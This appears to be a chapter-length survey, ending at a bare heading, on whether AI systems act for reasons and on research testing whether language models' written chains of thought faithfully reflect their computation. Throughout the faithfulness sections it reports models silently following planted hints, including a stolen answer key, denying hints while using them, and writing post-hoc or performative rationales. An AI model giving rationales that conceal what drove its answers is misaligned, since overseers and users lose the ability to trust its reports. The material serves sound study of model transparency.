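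According to Coetsee, someone who has once felt the force of a reason can later appreciate it without feeling anything, much as a person can think about red without seeing it. A zombie has never had such a feeling, and Coetsee concludes that robots cannot be full moral agents unless they are conscious. This may be a good account of how Huck appreciates his reason, but it leaves open whether another kind of being could appreciate it differently.

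### Blame and the Extension Argument

If an unconscious machine can be morally responsible, it can presumably act for reasons. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, examines the usual argument that it can, which he finds in Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage. He calls it the Extension Argument:

1. No difference between humans and highly developed unconscious machines matters to responsibility, because phenomenal consciousness has no effect on what people do.
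2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the consequences of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, then it is responsible.
5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are responsible.

Bernáth objects that the argument uses science to dismiss one moral conviction, that consciousness matters to responsibility, and then relies on less popular convictions about consequences. The argument's defenders could reply that moral convictions are trustworthy unless science refutes them. But he doesn't think science has shown that experience has no effects. If the success of physics without reference to consciousness showed that, it would also show that consciousness doesn't exist. Anyone who answers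 that we know from our own case that we are conscious must also take seriously how obvious it seems that pain makes you pull your hand away when a hammer hits your finger. He also doubts that anyone could determine whether holding machines responsible would do more good than harm, since philosophers can't agree about this even for people.

These are strong objections to the Extension Argument, but Semler doesn't use that argument. She can accept that feelings cause a great deal of human behaviour, as long as something else could play the same causal role.

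Bernáth also gives two arguments for the other side. One is that a robot carer could follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good, whereas people know from experience how much neglect hurts. This is close to Véliz's view of understanding. The other is that the aim of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel guilt or shame. Blaming somebody might therefore seem pointless if they agreed that they should have acted differently and promised to do better, but felt nothing.

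This may show that blaming a zombie is pointless, but it doesn't show that the zombie had no reason for what it did. We don't hold a dog morally responsible for eating someone's dinner, though it may have done so for a reason.

Bernáth suggests that people who want to hold machines responsible should turn to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" and argue that a community's practice of blaming determines who is responsible. But Madva (2019) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Strawson, that a responsible agent must itself be capable of attitudes such as resentment, and that these attitudes essentially involve feeling.

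Véliz also worries that if we blame algorithms, the people who built and used them will escape blame. This is a good reason to keep holding those people responsible. It isn't evidence about whether a program acts for reasons, since employers often have to answer for what their employees do, and employees plainly have reasons.

### What companies can prove

A company seems to act for reasons, even though it has no experience of its own. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011), think that companies can be moral agents without being conscious.

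Suppose a kettle maker recalls a product only if it has a real fault, the fault could start a fire, and a repair kit would not be enough. Three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Real fault? | Could start a fire? | Repair kit not enough? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

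Each question gets two votes out of three, so the company recalls the kettle, although every director thinks it shouldn't. The company's reason is that the kettle has a dangerous fault that a kit won't fix. No director believes this, so the company's reason can't simply be one that its directors share. Nor did any director feel all three considerations favouring a recall, which is a difficulty for the view that somebody must feel the force of every reason.

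If the company is an agent, the case proves that an agent can have reasons without having experience *of its own*. But it can't prove that reasons could exist without any experience at all, because conscious people inspected the kettle, understood what a fire is and cast the votes. Semler points out that her opponents could make this objection, and she doesn't rest her argument on companies. Bernáth finds it intuitive that a group can be an agent in a robust sense only if its members are conscious.

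We could imagine replacing the directors one at a time with unconscious programs that vote the same way. If the company still had reasons after the last replacement, the directors' consciousness would never have been necessary for it to have them. But someone who thinks it was necessary will say that the company lost its reasons during the replacements, so the thought experiment doesn't settle the question.

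### Does acting require a thought about oneself?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that companies can act without first-person thoughts and that action in general doesn't require them. When a company pays its taxes, for example, somebody in accounts must know that the *company* owes the money, but nobody has to think "*I* owe it". Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that moral agency does require first-person thoughts, because an agent needs them to be aware of its own actions. He leaves open whether such thoughts require phenomenal consciousness, but thinks that whether AI systems can be moral agents depends on the answer.

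Both claims could be true, since one is about action and the other is about moral agency. A chess program can move a bishop to win a rook without representing itself as the player. But suppose several copies of a program share a record of their work, which shows that copy 7 deleted the wrong file. Copy 7 has a reason to admit the mistake that the others lack, but it can't act on that reason unless it registers that it *is* copy 7, like the man who sees a burning coat on the security monitor. It could find out by checking its own number, which doesn't seem to require experience. It is harder to say whether this gives it a first-person thought or only information about a number.

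Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, focuses on *reflective self-consciousness*, the ability to make up one's own mind about what to think and do. This requires more than experience. A cat that has learned to associate the sound of a tin opener with food presumably feels something as it waits. But on Rousse's account it can't judge that the sound means food or ask whether that inference is good, so it has no standpoint from which to assess anything as a reason.

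Rousse lists six abilities that a thinker needs to be answerable for its beliefs. It must be able to follow the norms of the practice it is engaged in, commit itself to claims about how things are, keep those commitments over time, notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, revise them when they prove mistaken, and explain all this to others. For example, someone who judges that a food truck is closed should be ready to take this back if the window opens again. People don't have to do this all the time, but they must be able to when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them.

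This seems too strict an account of acting for reasons. If people keep using the tin opener for their own food, the cat will eventually stop coming. It is then responding to evidence, even if it never questions its expectation. The list is more plausible as an account of being answerable for one's reasons, which may require more than acting for them.

Rousse presents reflective self-consciousness as an ability of beings that have experience, but nothing on the list obviously has to be felt, so a zombie could presumably do everything on it. Rousse thinks the issue for a language model is whether it takes back a claim *because* the claim turned out to be mistaken, or merely produces different text because its input changed.

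## Testing whether a model's written rationale is faithful

A language model may write that it recommends a detour because a bridge is closed, when it actually recommends it because the user said she liked the other road. If only her remark made the difference, the closure was not the model's reason, whether or not models can have reasons.

A rationale is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not the rationale is correct. Take the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). A model that adds 5 and 12, gets 17, and writes exactly that has given a faithful rationale for a wrong answer. If a model instead reproduces the right answer, 30 cm, from its training and then writes out Pythagoras's theorem, its rationale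 is correct and plausible but unfaithful.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithfulness. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The answer has to depend only on the steps. The rationale has to include every important cause. The steps also have to meet proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness. The rationale can simplify the model's internal calculations, but its account of what caused what must be accurate. The condition about good reasoning seems out of place, since a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the four conditions jointly necessary.

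*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a rationale can be unfaithful. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already reached. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

### From prompt to text to answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) make the idea of faithfulness more exact by tracing how information travels between the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). If the chain of thought is faithful, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the text, along the path P → C → A. If it is unfaithful, some of that information goes directly from P to A, and the text doesn't show it. Jia and colleagues derive three requirements from this model.

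*Sufficiency* means that the text settles the answer:

H(A | C) is low

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit if someone who has read the text still thinks two answers equally likely, and 0 if the text leaves no doubt.

*Completeness* means that once you have read the text, the prompt tells you hardly anything more about the answer:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model writes the same rationale for two users but gives them different answers because one hinted at the answer she wanted, the rationale is incomplete. You would also need to see the prompt to predict the answer.

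*Necessity* means that A depends causally on C, so changing the text would change the answer. To establish this, someone has to alter the text and check whether the answer changes, because reading it isn't enough.

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues stop the model from drawing directly on part of its input when it computes the answer. They then compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers with and without that part:

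reliance on the shortcut = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity of the text = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability with the full input and q is its probability with the reduced input. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 with the full input, but 0.5 each with only the text. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits, so the prompt had a considerable direct influence. If the model still gives 0.9 and 0.1 with only the prompt, the divergence for the prompt alone is 0, and the text was unnecessary.

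Another of their measures of necessity leaves the whole input in place. For each token t, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in its internal representation would affect the answer, and call this g. The text's score is its share of the total:

(sum of g over C) / (sum of g over P, C and A)

They checked these measures on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where a hint had changed a model's answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sensitivity measure also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The divergence measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order, although its definition looks just as sensible.

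Even a rationale that met all three requirements could leave out the real reason. The text "The answer is B" determines the answer, leaves nothing for the prompt to add, and would probably change the answer if somebody altered the letter, yet it contains no reasons. A longer text can also leave out the real reason. If a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, and the model then takes its answer from that argument, the hint affects the answer only through a text that never mentions it. The same could be true of the recruiter with an implicit bias, if the bias makes A's skills look better to him and he then chooses A for those skills.

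### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a simpler test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). It requires no access to the inside of the model, and its usual form has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
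3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its new rationale admits that the hint made a difference.

In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues used a pattern instead of an explicit hint. They reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the rationales never mentioned the ordering.

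The following numbers are invented. A researcher asks a model 100 questions with four options each and then repeats them with hints. The model switches to the hinted option 40 times, and 10 of those 40 rationales mention the hint, so the rate is 10/40 = 25%. But models sometimes change their answers by chance, whatever the hint. Switches to options that nobody hinted at show roughly how often this happens. If there are 10 of these, spread over the two remaining options, that is 5 per option. About 5 of the 40 switches would then probably have happened anyway:

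corrected rate = 10 / (40 − 5) ≈ 29%

The correction matters more when the hint is weak. If the model switched to the hinted answer only 8 times, 5 of them by chance, and mentioned the hint twice, the correction would raise the mention rate from 25% (2 of 8) to 67% (2 of 3). The calculation assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options and that the model never mentions the hint when it switches by chance.

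### How often do models admit to using a hint?

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted six kinds of hint in questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to reason at length before answering. The unfaithful rationales tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints and still gave the hinted answer.

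Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from the same two tests. Five types of hint were text, citing a professor, a previous conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, the automatic grader, or a stolen answer key. A sixth type moved the hinted answer to position A. In 41,832 runs, the text hints made a model switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

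Young then classified those rationales in two ways. In one, software searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged the rationales in which the software found none. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the rationale *depended* on the hint.

| Source of the hint | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
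| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an admission. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, it has mentioned the hint without admitting that it followed it. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but a stricter judge might not.

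With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous, and that the model may have changed. He also counted every switch to the hinted option without correcting for chance, although he used settings that reduce random variation. Even this one kind of test therefore gives no single faithfulness score for DeepSeek-R1.

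Young also looked for hint-related words separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because final answers are usually short summaries of the working. But someone who reads only the final answer may see a rationale that omits an influence the chain of thought disclosed.

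Training can teach a model to rely on hints without mentioning them. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three times in four, and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, and its written reasoning seldom mentioned it. They also tried a modified training method that updated the model's parameters directly only through the computation at the positions of the written reasoning. With this method, the model mentioned the hint much more often. On other maths problems, a larger model trained by the modified method followed wrong hints about as often as one trained normally, but when the model trained by the modified method followed them, the hinted value appeared in its text about nine times out of ten. Training can therefore change whether a model reports an influence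 without removing the influence.

### Biases that nobody planted

Most users' prompts don't contain planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful rationales without using such hints. They asked fifteen models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

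Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no both when asked whether one place was south of another and when asked the reverse. For one question, it argued correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. For the other, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model was finding support for "no". In other pairs of questions, models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer.

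Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured one answer, yes or no, on that type of question, and its mistakes favoured the same answer. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, had 0.04%, or two pairs.

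Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the study by Chen and colleagues. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had influenced, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, most of which probably involved no strong bias.

Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, so it could give a different answer and still explain it faithfully. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, because the biases are systematic and were partly detectable inside the model before it began to write. But they claim only to measure *behavioural* faithfulness, which is whether the rationales and answers are consistent across questions. A model could pass such a test and still misdescribe its computation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly treat faithful self-description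 as consistency between how a model describes its behaviour and how it behaves.

### Changing the text

Planted hints and reversed questions reveal what a rationale leaves out. They don't show whether the steps it includes make any difference. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters by interfering with the text:

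- Cutting it short: they gave the model none of its rationale, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer never changes, the text probably came after the decision.
- Inserting an error: another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its own working.
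- Paraphrasing: another model reworded the text without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the wording was carrying information that a human reader would miss.
- Filler: they replaced the text with rows of dots. If accuracy stays as high as with the real text, the model benefits from the extra computation and not from what it wrote.

Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and the dots did not improve it. So for this model, the benefit of a chain of thought seemed to come from its ordinary content.

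In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose the correct option, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, it continued from there to 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model relied on the altered working even though the question still contained the right figure.

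This didn't happen everywhere. The last column of the table below gives roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the text, averaged over the places where they cut it.

| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
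| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| School science, hard (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| School science, easy (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

### Tasks that need the text

The worse the model did on a task without a rationale, the more its answers depended on the rationale, with only tiny exceptions. This makes sense because a model that can't do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results has to use what it wrote, whereas a model that can already get the answer without them can write almost anything and still give the same answer. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the difficulty of addition problems. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters also changed its answer after reasoning more often than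 the one with 175 billion did.

A rationale is probably more reliable when the model couldn't have done the task without it. But the evidence for this comes from 2023, and as models improve they can do more tasks without writing anything down. Even a model that needs its written working to finish a calculation could leave out the hint that made it choose one method over another. A rationale the model didn't need can also be faithful, just as someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 can truthfully say, after answering, that they remembered it.

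The verdict also depends on the model. In one example in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), removing part of the chain of thought changed two of five models' answers to the same question.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried a version of the cutting test on much newer models, using 100 grade-school maths problems. Mehta asked each model for an answer with working and then for the number alone, and counted the working as faithful if the two answers differed. The faithfulness rate was 54% for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

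These figures may be unreliable. When Mehta took five rationales per problem instead of one, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89%. But the model wrote each rationale independently, so writing more of them can't have changed how any one of them led to its answer. The measurement was probably faulty, perhaps in how the software extracted the numbers. The scoring is also odd in principle, because a model that adds correctly whether or not it writes a rationale gets zero, even if it describes its method accurately.

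Answers without reasoning are also getting harder to obtain. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates what models can do without a chain of thought, reports that some models often reasoned at length on certain tests despite instructions not to. Forcing Claude Opus 4.7 into a fixed answer format lowered its score on one test and slightly raised it on two others. Answers collected "without reasoning" for comparison may therefore involve some reasoning, or the restriction itself may affect them.

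### Using the words without following the argument

A model's answer can depend on a rationale without depending on the rationale's logic. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) scrambled rationales written by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, then had a model read them before answering. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% with no rationale, 84.2% with an intact one, and 83.5% with the sentences shuffled. It was 69.6% when all the words were shuffled individually and 78.3% when they were shuffled in groups of three.

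Removing the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference, so the model wasn't just copying a conclusion. Text on the right subject wasn't enough either, since Wikipedia passages on the same topics hardly helped.

On Boghossian's account, someone who infers a conclusion takes the premises to support it, and shuffled words seem unable to present premises that support anything. So the experiment gives some reason to doubt that models use their rationales as arguments. But a person given the sentences of a proof in the wrong order could often reorder them. Wang and Wei tested only how a model reads a finished text, and order may matter much more while a model is writing, when each step can draw on the one before.

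### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incomplete rationales with unfaithful ones. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any readable account must omit most of them. On three fairly small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of rationales as unfaithful. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced those rationales with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one. Some of the rationales had therefore affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. Another test, which retrains a model to forget individual steps, often gave even higher rates of faithfulness.

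*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar disagreement. When the model's initial belief was strong, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning, but unfaithful rationales were more common when the belief was weak. A test that looks for unchanged answers will therefore tend to flag different cases from one that looks for unfaithful text.

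Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. From n responses that gave the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint, they estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention it:

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint came close to 90%. The researchers take this as a sign that the single rationales were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But much of the rise comes simply from sampling more responses. If a model mentions a hint in one response out of ten, the chance that at least one of sixteen responses mentions it is about 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%, yet a user who reads a single response still has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint. The researchers' better evidence is that responses hardly ever mentioned hints hidden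 in metadata or visual marks, however many were collected, so models do seem to treat some influences differently from others.

An incomplete explanation is different from a false one. If you say you took the train because it was cheap, your account is incomplete if you don't mention that it was also raining, and false if the price made no difference to you. But hint tests concern influences that changed the model's answer, at least once researchers allow for chance, so omitting one is much more serious than omitting the rain.

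In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. It isn't sufficient because fluent text can misdescribe or omit what produced the answer. Besides the hint studies, they cite silent corrections, in which a model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. They presumably consider a chain of thought unnecessary because researchers can also investigate a model's computation directly.

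They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of how the model works, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they grant that hint tests may overstate the problem, but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They still recommend reading chains of thought, provided people check them by other means before relying on them.

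The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all rationales are faithful. The caution of Barez and colleagues seems right for a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, because the doctor can't tell whether a rationale is faithful from its plausibility. But that caution doesn't imply that the reasons a model writes never affect its answers. When changing 24% to 20% in the working changes the answer, the working is at least part of why the model answered as it did.

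## Comparing written rationales with the model's internal computation

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to show that its answer depends on the text. To learn what the model computed before it wrote the first word, or between one word and the next, they have to look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. It is hard to work out what these numbers represent and whether they affect the answer.

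### Probes, features and interventions

The small networks that detect information about truth in a model's activations are *probes*. Researchers can also train a probe to predict which answer the model will eventually give. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) found that simple probes, which read the activations at a single token, predicted a model's final answer hardly better than chance. Probes that could use activations across many tokens predicted it well, so the activations did contain the information.

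*Feature tracing* is an attempt to follow a model's computation step by step. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output.

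An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, which doesn't match the original exactly. The graph also doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. People choose the labels for its features. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

An *intervention* changes an internal state of the original model to see whether the answer changes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph suggested that Texas was an intermediate step. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's representation of the state affects its answer. But the model also had a more direct route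 from Dallas to Austin, so Texas was only part of the explanation. Interventions can also push activations to values they would never normally have. Some swaps worked only with a stronger push, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's computation and its own account of it comes from the same research, which Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59 and found two sets of features working in parallel:

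- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. It works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Neither the estimate of 92 nor the last digit, 5, is enough alone, but together they give 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

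The researchers also tested the table entry by intervening on it while the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task that doesn't look like arithmetic. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, which the model correctly predicted as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

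The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced the 95 in this conversation and found that it came from the same features as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely explanation. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do sums without such a guide, and it developed its own method.

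The model's account is partly right, since 6 + 9 does determine the last digit. It is also a valid proof that the answer is 95, so users can rely on it to check the sum. But it is false as a description of how the model computed the answer, because the graph contains no carrying and the account leaves out the estimate.

The model may still have had a reason to answer 95. The addition features help produce the output, but the model apparently can't report them, just as Ines can't state the rule of grammar her brain uses. Someone who thinks a reason must be available to whoever acts on it wouldn't count these features as the model's reasons anyway. If the model has a reason for its answer, a better candidate is that the numbers were 36 and 59.

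A model's written rationale sometimes matches its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched features for an intermediate result, the square root of 64. When the task was the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Anthropic acknowledges that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

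### Writing on after the answer is settled

Boppana and colleagues studied when reasoning models settle on an answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests, the broad MMLU and the much harder GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from the text so far whether the model had committed to an answer.

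On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were usually right from early on, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The mismatch between the probe and Gemini is the difference in how fast their accuracy improved as the text went on, so 0 means they improved at the same rate. It was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

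In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to option B before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text *performative*. In another example, a question about Python, the model first favoured the answer for an older version, then noted at step 38 that the question was about Python 3 and switched. The probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

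In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU, probe confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and retractions made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. So a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" seems to be some sign of real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues didn't find that such phrases consistently came before or after the change in the activations.

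The word "performative" may imply more than the experiment supports. A probe that predicts B shows that the model is likely to end up at B, and the forced answer shows that it would choose B if it had to stop. Neither shows that further writing is pointless, since people who are fairly sure of an answer sometimes find a mistake when they read the other options. Here, though, the checking seldom mattered. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU and cut the amount of text by 68%.

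If the model had already selected B before it wrote its arguments, those arguments can't have caused the initial selection, though they could still describe what did.

### Which steps matter?

A text that matters overall may contain many steps that don't. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps by running the model again from different points in its own text. Their measure, the *advantage* of a step, is

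advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

Each probability was estimated from 50 new continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote, in nearly the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This raised the probability from about 0.52 to 0.94, because the model had misplaced a minus sign.

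Du and colleagues tested whether readers could tell such steps apart, using language models as the readers and mostly mathematical working by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1, so ranking the steps at random would score about 0.02 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. Because the measurements are noisy, even a reader who knew the true advantages would score only about 0.6. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of that. After training, readers reached 0.28 to 0.30 on working that led to a wrong answer, but at most 0.10 on working that led to a right one.

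The low scores suggest that reading a solution is an unreliable way to pick out its "key step". But a step with no advantage can still be logically necessary, as Du and colleagues accept. Suppose a model has to add up a bill and always writes down the subtotal. Removing the subtotal and letting the model continue changes nothing, because the model writes it again. Their measure identifies where the outcome was still undecided, and many steps that the answer depends on come after that.

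The same point affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. Qwen3-1.7B was likely to answer correctly from the first step in 61% of responses with its thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They infer that thinking helps by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each of the 50 continuations included all the reasoning that the model went on to write, so a high chance of a correct answer at the first step doesn't show that the model had already solved the problem. To show that, researchers have to cut the reasoning off, as Boppana and colleagues did.

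Du and colleagues also gave the thinking model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome. With the cue, 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Measuring whether steps change the likely outcome adds to the usual hint test, because even a step that openly mentioned the cue might have had no effect on the answer by the time the model wrote it.

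### Putting internal states into words

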